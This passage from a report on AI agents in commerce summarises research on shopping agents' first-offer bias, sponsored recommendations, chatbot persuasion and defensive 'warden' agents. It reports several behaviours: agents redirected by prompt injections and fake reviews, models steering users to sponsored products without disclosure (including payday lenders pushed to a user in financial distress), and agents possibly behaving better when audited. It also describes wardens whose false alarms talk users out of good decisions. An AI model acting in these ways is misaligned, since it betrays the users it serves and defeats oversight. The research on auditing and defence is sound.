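*V* is the value of having the whole request met, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price paid. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music, so *V* is $22. If her agent pays $10 at a suitable restaurant, she gains $12. If it pays $9 at one without music, she loses $9, although a real customer would presumably still get some value from the flautas. *Consumer welfare* is the total of these gains and losses over all completed purchases.

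GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when they received the three best matches for each request. The agents did worse when they had to find matches themselves. Most of the proprietary models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, because they could ask about features such as live music.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so this was not its best performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that didn't produce better purchases. The researchers suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses gave agents more text to keep track of and made a poor early offer more likely.

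Across the models, agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third rarely or never. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but the advantage was smaller in at least one case. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several identical offers, but a business has less reason to offer a better price if it can win by answering quickly.

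The researchers also had some businesses add false or manipulative text to their descriptions, including fake awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and prompt injections.

| Model | Fake awards, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect with the stronger version |
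| GPT-4o | Increased payments to the manipulator | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Increased payments, especially with fake awards and reviews | Often redirected all payments |

An agent can resist manipulation and still buy too hastily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation attempt, but in some conditions it always took the first offer. A business could then make the sale without lying if it replied first.

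All of these models are now out of date, and no one seems to have published a direct repeat with 2026 models. Related tests suggest that the problem has changed more than disappeared. In *PriceBench*, five small models chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, while the other 23 models' choices depended on the hotels themselves. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers still strongly favored whichever option came first. Both tests presented the options together, so they don't show how today's agents behave when one offer arrives before the others.

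### Why an agent takes the first acceptable offer

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. It makes sense when looking is expensive. Suppose that suitable washing machines cost between $400 and $500, with every price in that range equally likely, and that the best offer so far is *p*. The average saving from getting one more quote is:

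*(p − 400)² / 200*

The shopper should get another quote if this saving is larger than the quote's cost. If each quote costs a person $8 worth of time, she should accept any price up to $440. If a quote costs an agent only 50 cents, it should hold out for $410 or less. The agent would then pay about $405 on average, plus about $5 for quotes, compared with an average of $450 if it took the first offer. Agents should therefore be pickier than people, so their haste in *Magentic Marketplace* is surprising.

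The researchers had told the agents to find the lowest price that met every requirement, so the agents' step-by-step way of working is a more likely cause than a lack of instructions. When a suitable offer arrives, the agent can finish the task by paying, while waiting may bring nothing. It often can't tell whether another business is about to reply.

Training may add to the problem by making models too agreeable. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent, not yet trained to negotiate, that had three possible buyers and a list price of $34.99. It accepted $19 in the third round, 25 cents above cost. After training on negotiations, the agent spent the first three rounds asking each buyer for the full price to learn how much they might pay. This is only one example, but it suggests that developers can train agents to be less hasty.

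### Ways to make agents compare offers

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of quotes. With the same washing machine prices, the lowest of *k* quotes averages:

*400 + 100 / (k + 1)*

That comes to $425 for three quotes, $417 for five and $409 for ten. Getting three quotes captures half of the possible saving over taking the first one. The payment software should block payment until three quotes have arrived. It should also check that they come from different businesses, or one seller could send all three under different names. Even then, the agent might collect three quotes and choose the first.

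If businesses submitted sealed offers by a deadline and the agent received them all at once, responding first would no longer be an advantage. Businesses would have to offer a good price from the start because they couldn't see what competitors charged before making their own offers. However, someone with a flooded kitchen might reasonably prefer to hire the first plumber who answers than to wait for the deadline.

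Bansal and colleagues tested neither remedy, but their results give some reason to think sealed offers could help. When they listed three identical businesses together, the frontier models chose each about equally often. But in the mock shop, where the lists were longer, Allouah and colleagues found that models still favored certain positions, even when they received the products as plain data and were told to ignore position.

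Shuffling the offers would be fairer to businesses, since none could count on the best position. It wouldn't do much for the customer, because an agent that always picks the first item on a shuffled list is choosing at random. The agent could instead compare the same offers several times in different orders and, if its choice keeps changing, ask the user to decide. For a washing machine, the model could check which offers meet the requirements, and ordinary software could then pick the one with the lowest total price.

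An agent also needs a rule for when to stop bargaining. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated a final price, and reached the 30-round limit without a deal.

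## Whose interests does an agent serve, and how far can it steer its user?

The shopping agents in the last section often chose badly because they chose too quickly or favored products in certain positions on the page. An agent can also choose badly for its user because its provider earns more when it picks something other than the best option for her. The user can't easily tell these causes apart, because she sees only a recommendation or a receipt.

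### How providers make money

Suppose two washing machines meet the woman's requirements, one for $430 and one for $490. If she pays a monthly subscription for her agent, the provider earns the same whichever she buys, and it wants her to be satisfied enough to renew. But a confident summary may satisfy her as much as a thorough search. The provider also has a reason to stop searching early, because each search costs it money and her fee is fixed.

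A provider that earns a 4% commission gets $17.20 from a $430 machine and $19.60 from a $490 one. The extra $2.40 is hardly worth the risk of annoying a customer. The incentive to recommend the more expensive machine is much stronger if the shop selling the $430 one pays no commission, because the provider then earns either $19.60 or nothing. Commissions are therefore most likely to hurt users when they lead an agent to ignore shops that don't pay commission.

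Advertising lets a company offer an agent for free. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but over 50 million subscribers, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). In September the company opened them to Amazon's advertisers, Hale (2026) reports in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*. The same month, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users click an ad to chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. OpenAI labels these chats as ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers, according to Choi (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24.

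ChatGPT's ordinary ads also appear below its answers, separate from the text. That works for a chatbot, but an agent that makes a purchase by itself may not produce an answer to place an ad below.

Ads can also reach an agent through its tools. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, examined 101,363 MCP servers that anyone can use without logging in, and found evidence of ads on only 579 of them (0.57%). Among 6,499 of these ads, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Even a clear label reaches the user only if the model passes it on. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a standard field that marks each ad, so the user's software can display the label whatever the model writes.

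A company that owns a marketplace earns money from sales, sellers' ads and data about shoppers. In May 2026 Amazon combined its buying features into Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's full shopping history. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that customers can't tell how the tool weighs Amazon's products against others, or whether its recommendations reflect their interests, Amazon's profit margins or advertising deals.

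### How models treat a sponsor's products

An incentive for the company harms the user only if it changes what the agent does. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a change in 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged each model to favor airlines that paid the company a commission, but didn't require it to. The model then chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price.

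Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to people who seemed well off (64.1%) than to people who seemed poor (48.6%).

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative and, when they did, failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. Telling models to consider only the customer's interests helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

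Maier and colleagues repeated the main tests with 12 models. The ten that weren't in the original study recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. In a test with payday lenders as sponsors, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted them to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. Many of the models in both studies are now out of date, and the researchers wrote the sponsors' instructions themselves. The results show how readily a model may serve a sponsor if the company running it asks, but they don't measure how many companies give such instructions.

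### Agent advocates and platform agents

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that the safest response is to change whom the agent works for. They classify intermediaries by whether they represent one side, as a lawyer does, or go between two, as a matchmaker does. They also ask whose interests the intermediary advances and how far it controls what the two sides can do. By their account, today's big platforms go between buyers and sellers, serve their own interests and set the terms. A platform agent would do the same with far more knowledge of its user.

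They expect this to cause several kinds of harm. An ad system makes statistical guesses about millions of people, but an agent that handles a person's mail, shopping and calendar could influence her individually. It could favor products from the company that owns it once she had stopped comparing shops herself. It could select and summarize her news, and its built-in rules could stop her from doing things the company disliked. Switching to another agent would also become harder over time, because the new one would have to learn her habits from scratch.

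Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents will dominate by default. The large companies already have the users and the data, they need a return on billions of dollars of investment, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals.

An agent advocate could run on its user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read a platform's pages for her without showing her the ads, combine her social media feeds, or deal directly with a seller's agent. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to support such agents with public computing power and capable open models, and with shared standards and competition rules that stop platforms from blocking them.

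In *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, Reisman and Whitt (2024) distinguished an agent's capability from its "agentiality", or how faithfully it represents its user. They argued that developers had concentrated on capability. A highly capable agent that does not represent its user faithfully could be very effective at serving someone else's interests.

Platform agents have real advantages too. Large companies have experienced security teams, while OpenClaw users have to decide which strangers' skills to install. A company that runs the agent, the shop and the payment service can make them work together smoothly, as Alibaba and its affiliate do with Qwen. Ads or commissions can pay for an agent for people who can't afford a subscription. If an order goes wrong, the customer has one company to complain to, whereas with an advocate, the developer, the model company, the shop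 and the card issuer might all blame one another.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that platform agents would probably be more convenient and that central control makes rules easier to enforce. They also admit that nobody has found a way to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a company could later turn an advocate into a platform agent. An advocate that relied on another company's model could inherit any commercial preferences in that model. Still, they see the two types as ends of a spectrum and would move as far toward advocates as safety allows.

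Their argument is strongest when an agent chooses among sellers, because the choice may affect a platform's income. It is weaker for a task like tracking a parcel, where the platform and the customer want the same thing. The woman could have an independent agent choose her washing machine and still order it through Amazon.

### Persuasion, manipulation and omission

A conflict of interest matters more if the agent can change what its user wants or believes. An agent persuades her openly when it gives reasons she can check and weigh, such as the $490 machine's lower water use. It manipulates her when it bypasses her judgment, for example by inventing a deadline or exaggerating the risk that a cheap machine will flood her kitchen.

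An agent can also steer her by what it leaves out or plays down, even if everything it writes is true. It might never mention the $430 machine, put it at the bottom of a long list, or ask her only about features on which the $490 machine does better.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define it as hidden influence over someone's decisions. That could include leaving out the cheaper machine, since the woman doesn't know the agent did so. But a countdown clock on a checkout page can rush her into buying without hiding anything, so other accounts focus on whether an influence engages a person's reasoning. One rough test is whether the influence would still work if she knew who was paying for it and what the agent had left out.

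### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that measured how far a chatbot can steer shoppers. The experiments involved a total of 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software randomly assigned sponsorship to a fifth of the books they saw, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

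One group used a search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. People in the other four groups each talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one of these groups, the model placed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

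| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's score is the percentage of the books they identified as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average across participants.

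Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Switching from search to a neutral chat made no significant difference, but the rate more than doubled when the model had instructions to persuade. All five models were about equally persuasive. Only 22.3% of people reported noticing any bias in the ordinary persuasive chat, and 14.6% did when the model tried to hide it. Concealment made the model less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books much more often than they did with the search page.

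Disclosure had surprisingly little effect. The warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. They may still help somewhat, since the standard errors are compatible with effects ranging from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers tested the labels in the second experiment, about three weeks after testing the same chat without labels.

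The models persuaded people partly by neglecting the unsponsored books. In the ordinary persuasive chat, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often added warnings about the latter. Warnings and flat descriptions of unsponsored books were better predictors than praise of whether someone chose a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. They rarely fabricated information outright.

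One result suggests that the persuasion did less harm than these figures imply. After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. If the chatbots had talked people into books they didn't want, more of those people should have taken the dollar. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people.

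Another explanation is that the sponsors were chosen at random, so the sponsored books were about as good as the others and people lost little by following the chatbot's advice. A real advertiser might pay to promote something worse or more expensive. The choice between a dollar and a book was also a crude test, since most people in every group preferred the dollar, though the average price in the catalog was $7.40.

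The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the persuasive chats, including the one with labels, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had kept their book kept it again. But the experiment involved one short session and a cheap product, and people might react differently if they learned that their agent had steered them into a mortgage.

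### Steering with a question

An agent can influence a purchase through the questions it asks before recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this in a simulation with synthetic shoppers. One model asked a shopper a question, and a separate model recommended one of two products. The recommender received the question and the answer but no information about which product had a sponsor. Each shopper was a set of hidden weights for three product features and answered honestly.

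The value of a product to a shopper was:

*U = Σ wⱼvⱼ / 10 − (p − p_min) / 400*

Here *wⱼ* is the weight the shopper gives to feature *j*, *vⱼ* is the product's score out of ten on that feature, *p* is its price and *p_min* is the lower of the two prices. In one example, headphones A are strong on one feature, headphones B are more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. To promote B, the agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The shopper truthfully chooses comfort, and the recommender picks B. But if she cares most about the feature A is strong on, which the agent didn't mention, A is worth 0.760 to her and B 0.525.

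Li ran 40 such cases. After a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the questioner only that the platform would benefit from a sale changed nothing. When the questioner was explicitly told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's, the rate rose to 70%. Twelve shoppers got a worse result than with the neutral question, and none got a better one.

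The simulation shows that an honest recommender can end up serving a sponsor if somebody else chooses the question. It doesn't measure how often this happens, because every product category followed the same simple pattern and Li designed the harmful question.

### Politics and personal decisions

Most research on AI persuasion concerns opinions. Two meta-analyses described in Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* found that AI was about as persuasive as people. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, reported a larger effect in online debates when GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent. The odds that the opponent would move toward its side were then 81% higher than with a human debater. Without that information, GPT-4 had no clear advantage.

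In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while personalization made a much smaller difference. The most persuasive setup moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the change.

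Voters' views of candidates in a major US election were harder to change. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues found that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by about four points on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points.

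In both studies, the models persuaded people mainly with facts and arguments, which resembles open persuasion. But the methods that made Hackenburg and colleagues' models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a person could weigh those claims carefully and still come to the wrong conclusion.

AI persuasion can also leave people better informed. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. The participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not weakened two months later.

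In *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a trial with 2,302 participants, in which people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships. Of those who received advice, 75% said they had followed it. After two to three weeks, they were no better off than people who had chatted with the model about hobbies.

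These experiments involved brief conversations, but a personal agent might work for someone for years. Its user could come to trust it more, or she could learn to discount its advice if earlier advice had served her badly.

### How to detect a disloyal agent

The woman who buys one washing machine is unlikely to discover that her agent ignored a cheaper one. She doesn't see the rejected offers, and $60 isn't enough to justify investigating. An auditor, such as a consumer organization or a regulator, can look for patterns across many purchases.

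The auditor could choose shopping requests for which it knows the better option, then see what the agent recommends. But a bad choice doesn't prove disloyalty. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that misleading cues in the description of a worse option could lead even highly capable models to recommend it. In the mock shop described in the last section, GPT-4.1 sometimes failed to pick the cheapest of several identical products, although nobody had paid to influence its choice.

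An auditor can distinguish carelessness from favoritism toward sponsors by varying which product has a sponsor. Suppose the auditor runs 200 tests, each with a better and a worse washing machine, and makes the worse one the sponsored product in a random half. A careless but loyal agent should make about as many mistakes in each half. If the agent makes nine mistakes and eight favor the sponsor, chance alone would produce eight or more in the sponsor's favor only about 2% of the time. An outside auditor could create the sponsorship by buying ads for a test product.

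The test accounts should look like ordinary customers, because a shopping agent could behave better when it detected an audit, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. Some accounts should appear to belong to rich users and others to poor users, given the difference Wu and colleagues found between the two groups.

A log of an agent's instructions, its searches, the offers it rejected and the questions it asked could show how it reached a recommendation. Checking only whether the recommendation fits the conversation isn't enough. In a sample of 20 of Li's conversations with the slanted question, an AI judge found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly worse for the shopper. When the judge checked whether the question had covered the main trade-off, it flagged all 20.

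Some kinds of influence wouldn't appear in such a log. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes finding the neurons that make a model more likely to recommend a particular brand, then letting advertisers pay to strengthen them. The agent's written instructions would look normal. Tests with planted options could still reveal the influence, because they depend only on what the agent chooses.

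Users can do a simpler check themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before a recommendation. When Maier and colleagues tested this, the rate of choosing the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open models and from 53% to zero for the two older OpenAI models. However, every model in that test had been given both flights. A table can't include a cheaper washing machine that the agent never looked up, and it may not show a borrower that every loan listed is a bad idea.

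For a large purchase, the user could check their agent by giving the same request to a second agent from a company with different sources of income. The two agents might agree because they use the same model or leave out the same shops, so agreement is weak evidence that the user's agent is loyal. But if the second agent finds the $430 machine, the woman can save $60 without knowing why her own agent missed it.

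## Can a defensive agent protect people from persuasion?

A *defensive agent* is meant to protect a person from manipulation, fraud or data loss caused by others. It can step in while a chatbot or caller is still trying to persuade them, whereas checking a purchase with a second agent helps only after the first has made its recommendation. In the few experiments so far, defensive agents sharply reduced how often people gave in to a manipulative chatbot. But they also made some people distrust honest advice, and this harm could outweigh the benefit if manipulation is rare.

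### What a defensive agent can do

One option is to filter what reaches the user. *Proactive Defense* (2025) describes an agent that finds fallacies in a text and rewrites it without them. The agent is instructed to keep all the information and add no explanations, so the user can't tell what it changed. She still makes the decision, but if the agent mistakes a good argument for a fallacy, she never gets to consider it.

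Annotation leaves the original message in place and marks the suspicious parts. The user can compare the labels with the text and disagree with them, as long as she takes the time to read both.

An adviser sends its user private notes during a conversation, such as a suggested question to ask. The user can ignore them, but advice is a form of persuasion, so a biased adviser could steer the user too.

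Finally, an agent can deal with the other party in its user's place. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) mentions a phone assistant that answers unknown calls and talks to the caller to work out whether it is a person or a machine. The user feels no pressure, but the assistant now decides who gets through, and it might turn away a hospital calling from an unfamiliar number.

### The warden experiments

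In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an adviser, which they call a *warden*, on both people and language models. The warden is a second language model that reads the conversation and can send the user a short private note after each message from the other agent. It can't block messages or see the other agent's private reasoning.

In the human study, 120 people each made four decisions, talking to an AI before each one. They chose a job candidate, a business plan to pitch and a fund to invest in, and decided how much file access to give a coding agent. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant toward a fund that paid its broker a high fee. In the other two, it helped honestly. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations, and the others had none.

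The adversary got its target decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the business pitch. The 19-point drop in the hiring task was not statistically significant. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than the adversary, Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers then replaced the people with language models and ran 16,212 conversations across 14 scenarios, including one where a sales representative pushes a nonprofit to buy a premium plan it doesn't need. In the main comparison, wardens reduced the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. To find out how capable a warden has to be, the researchers used the strongest model in each of seven families as the adversary and the weakest as its target.

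| Warden | Adversary's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Same model as the target | 13.5% |
| Mid-sized model | 12.8% |
| Same model as the adversary | 10.8% |

A copy of the target could therefore protect it almost as well as a far stronger model. This is probably because the copy has an easier task, since it only has to look for pressure and not keep the conversation going. Telling the target to be skeptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

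In simulations, the adversary's success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern and suggest a response than when it could send only a fixed risk warning. Wachowiak and colleagues haven't repeated that comparison with people. People also followed the warden's advice less closely than the simulated targets did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much they would help a person.

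### Specific warnings and general ones

Other experiments also suggest that a warning works better when it refers to something the chatbot has just written. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some of them saw a permanent banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot slightly less, but were just as convinced they were right and no more willing to make amends.

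In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing a harmful belief. Some saw tags on manipulative replies and could click to see the phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the chatbot's hidden aim explained. On a 100-point scale, people without these annotations moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief, and people with them moved 3.3.

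No real defender could match those annotations, because the software took them from the manipulator's plan. When the researchers tried a language model that read only the text, its labels barely agreed with those of two human coders, who agreed only moderately with each other. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the study couldn't measure the harm from false alarms.

Even with the annotations, people didn't push back at all in 40.5% of their replies. Smith and colleagues worry that such a tool could become a "protective honeypot", making people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulator when they would do better to leave.

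*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a real manipulation detector. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points. In one group, when the detector found manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and showed a question to think about, which people could dismiss. That group followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the group with no defence.

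Requiring people to type a reply to the dog before continuing didn't help further. That group followed 63.0% of the suggestions, not significantly different from either of the other two groups. Groups that were instead briefed on manipulation beforehand followed about 60%, also not significantly fewer than the group with no defence. With only 30 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

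In most of the ten decisions, participants chose whether to accept a suggestion, so a warning that made them refuse more suggestions of any kind would have looked like protection. One of the hotel choices is better evidence because participants had to pick one of two hotels. The chatbot praised the one with the higher price and lower ratings, and half of the group with no defence chose it, compared with 13% of the group with dismissable warnings.

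### False alarms and excess caution

A warden can also talk its user out of a good decision. In the human study by Wachowiak and colleagues, honest AIs succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated honest advice about the best expected return as manipulation, which reinforced some people's worries about the worst case. In the hiring task, it mistook ordinary comparisons between candidates for attempts to steer the user.

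Some of this caution did little harm. People who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered to upload just the file it needed. But in the simulations, where the models followed the warden more closely, honest agents' success fell by 14.8 points.

False alarms become a bigger problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 5% of conversations are manipulative, and that a warden catches 90% of those but also raises an alarm in 10% of honest ones. In 1,000 conversations it gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms are correct. In general:

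*share of alarms that are correct = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)*

Here *b* is the share of conversations that are manipulative, *h* is the share of those that the warden catches, and *f* is its false alarm rate. In the table, *h* is always 90%.

| Manipulative conversations | Correct alarms if *f* = 10% | Correct alarms if *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
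| 50% | 90% | 99% |

If 5% of conversations are manipulative, only 34% of a warden's alarms would be correct even if it caught every manipulative conversation. Reducing false alarms would raise that share far more than catching more manipulation would.

The detector in *AI Watchdog* shows how a test can make a defensive agent's alarms look more reliable than they would be where manipulation is rarer. In the group that could dismiss warnings, each person saw 28 chatbot messages, ten of which the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. On average, the detector caught 8.7 of the ten and wrongly flagged 4.1 of the other 18, so about 68% of its alarms were correct. If only 5% of the messages had been manipulative, about 17% of its alarms would have been correct at the same error rates.

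A user cares more about her decisions than about the alarms. If the results from the human warden study held everywhere and 5% of conversations were manipulative, a warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions in every 1,000 conversations and spoil about 82 good ones. It would prevent more than it spoiled only if at least a fifth of conversations were manipulative. This estimate is rough because the 8.6-point drop in good decisions comes from only about 240 honest conversations, and it counts all decisions equally. At a rate of 5%, the warden would still be worth having if a prevented mistake mattered about five times as much as a spoiled good decision. A mistake could easily matter that much in a call about moving one's savings, but probably not in a choice between restaurants.

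The simplest remedy is to run the warden only where manipulation is common or expensive, such as when a stranger asks for money. It could stay silent while its user compares washing machines, then warn its user if a seller asks for a same-day bank transfer.

### Scam calls and deceptive web pages

Detecting scam calls is a natural use for a defensive agent, but most of the evidence still comes from laboratories. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 571 Korean phone scams in which the caller posed as a prosecutor. The best model classified 98% of test conversations correctly, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

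The difference in false alarms was much larger. About half of the test conversations were honest, and GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 20% of those, compared with about 2% for the small model. If 1% of calls were scams, GPT-4o would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct one, and the small model about two. The small model's false alarm rate might be higher in everyday use, because all the honest conversations in the data were about police summonses.

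The researchers also played a simulated scam call to 98 people. Those who got the model's predictions of what the caller would say next were more suspicious at the end (5.7) than those who got no help (4.4), but a single warning produced nearly the same score (5.6). Everyone knew the caller might be a scammer, and nobody had money at stake. Kim and colleagues point out that a real scammer can persuade a victim to ignore a warning, for instance with forged court documents.

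*One Size Fits All?* (2025) describes other obstacles. A detector has to trade accuracy against speed, and scammers can reword their messages to get past it. Some Pixel phones already run Google's Scam Detection, which warns users during suspicious calls, but no one seems to have published a controlled trial of whether such warnings reduce losses.

Older browser warnings give some idea of how people respond in everyday life. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users ignored no more than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, which may have taught people to ignore them.

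There is less evidence on tools that help people resist deceptive page designs, such as a pre-ticked box for insurance. The studies that Poonsiriwong and colleagues review mostly measured what people learned or whether they found a tool useful. One tool, Dark Pita, explains deceptive designs and lets users change them. Fifteen people tried it for two weeks, but the researchers didn't test whether it improved the participants' decisions.

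### Can a defender itself be swayed?

A user who sends an agent to deal with a pushy website could end up worse off than if she went there herself. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave agents 700 tasks on pages with deceptive designs, including 100 saved copies of real pages. On the real pages, the designs worked on agents 55% to 71% of the time and on people 33% of the time. On pages generated for the study, claims about a product's popularity swayed GPT-5 in 89% of cases and people in 18%. One agent recognized a confusing double negative as a trick but still reasoned about it incorrectly and agreed to share its user's data.

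Defending an agent with a second model helped, but the agent still did worse than people. On the generated pages, agents with no defense did what the user wanted in 23.4% of tasks. That rose to 42.6% when their instructions described the tricks, and to 58.3% when a second model pointed out the deceptive parts of each page. People succeeded in 81% of tasks without help.

These models are now out of date, but better models may not fully solve the problem. Larger versions of one model, Qwen-2.5 VL, fell for the designs more often than smaller ones. The larger versions also completed more tasks, so the smaller ones may simply have got stuck before reaching the designs. *Don't Click That* (2026) instead trains the agent to resist them.

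A warden has to read everything the persuader writes, and this could influence it even if the text contains no hidden instructions, which the next section covers. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion affects an agent's later work on an unrelated task. They argued with an agent about a topic such as climate engineering until it stated a position, then had it write code or research a question such as how to quit smoking. Agents that had heard persuasive arguments spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more sites than agents that had held a neutral conversation.

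The persuasion doesn't seem to have corrupted the agents' research, though. Agents with no earlier conversation also worked longer and visited more sites than those that had a neutral one. Agents that changed their position behaved much like those that didn't, and how easily an agent was persuaded didn't reliably predict how much its later work changed. The main model, GPT-4.1 nano, also changed its position and kept the new one in 51.5% of trials in which nobody argued with it, so its stated opinions were already unreliable.

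None of these agents was a defender, so the experiment doesn't show whether a persuader could win over a warden. It does suggest that researchers should test for this by checking whether the warden still sends useful warnings after a long, friendly conversation, because asking for its opinion of the other agent could be misleading.

### Will defence keep up?

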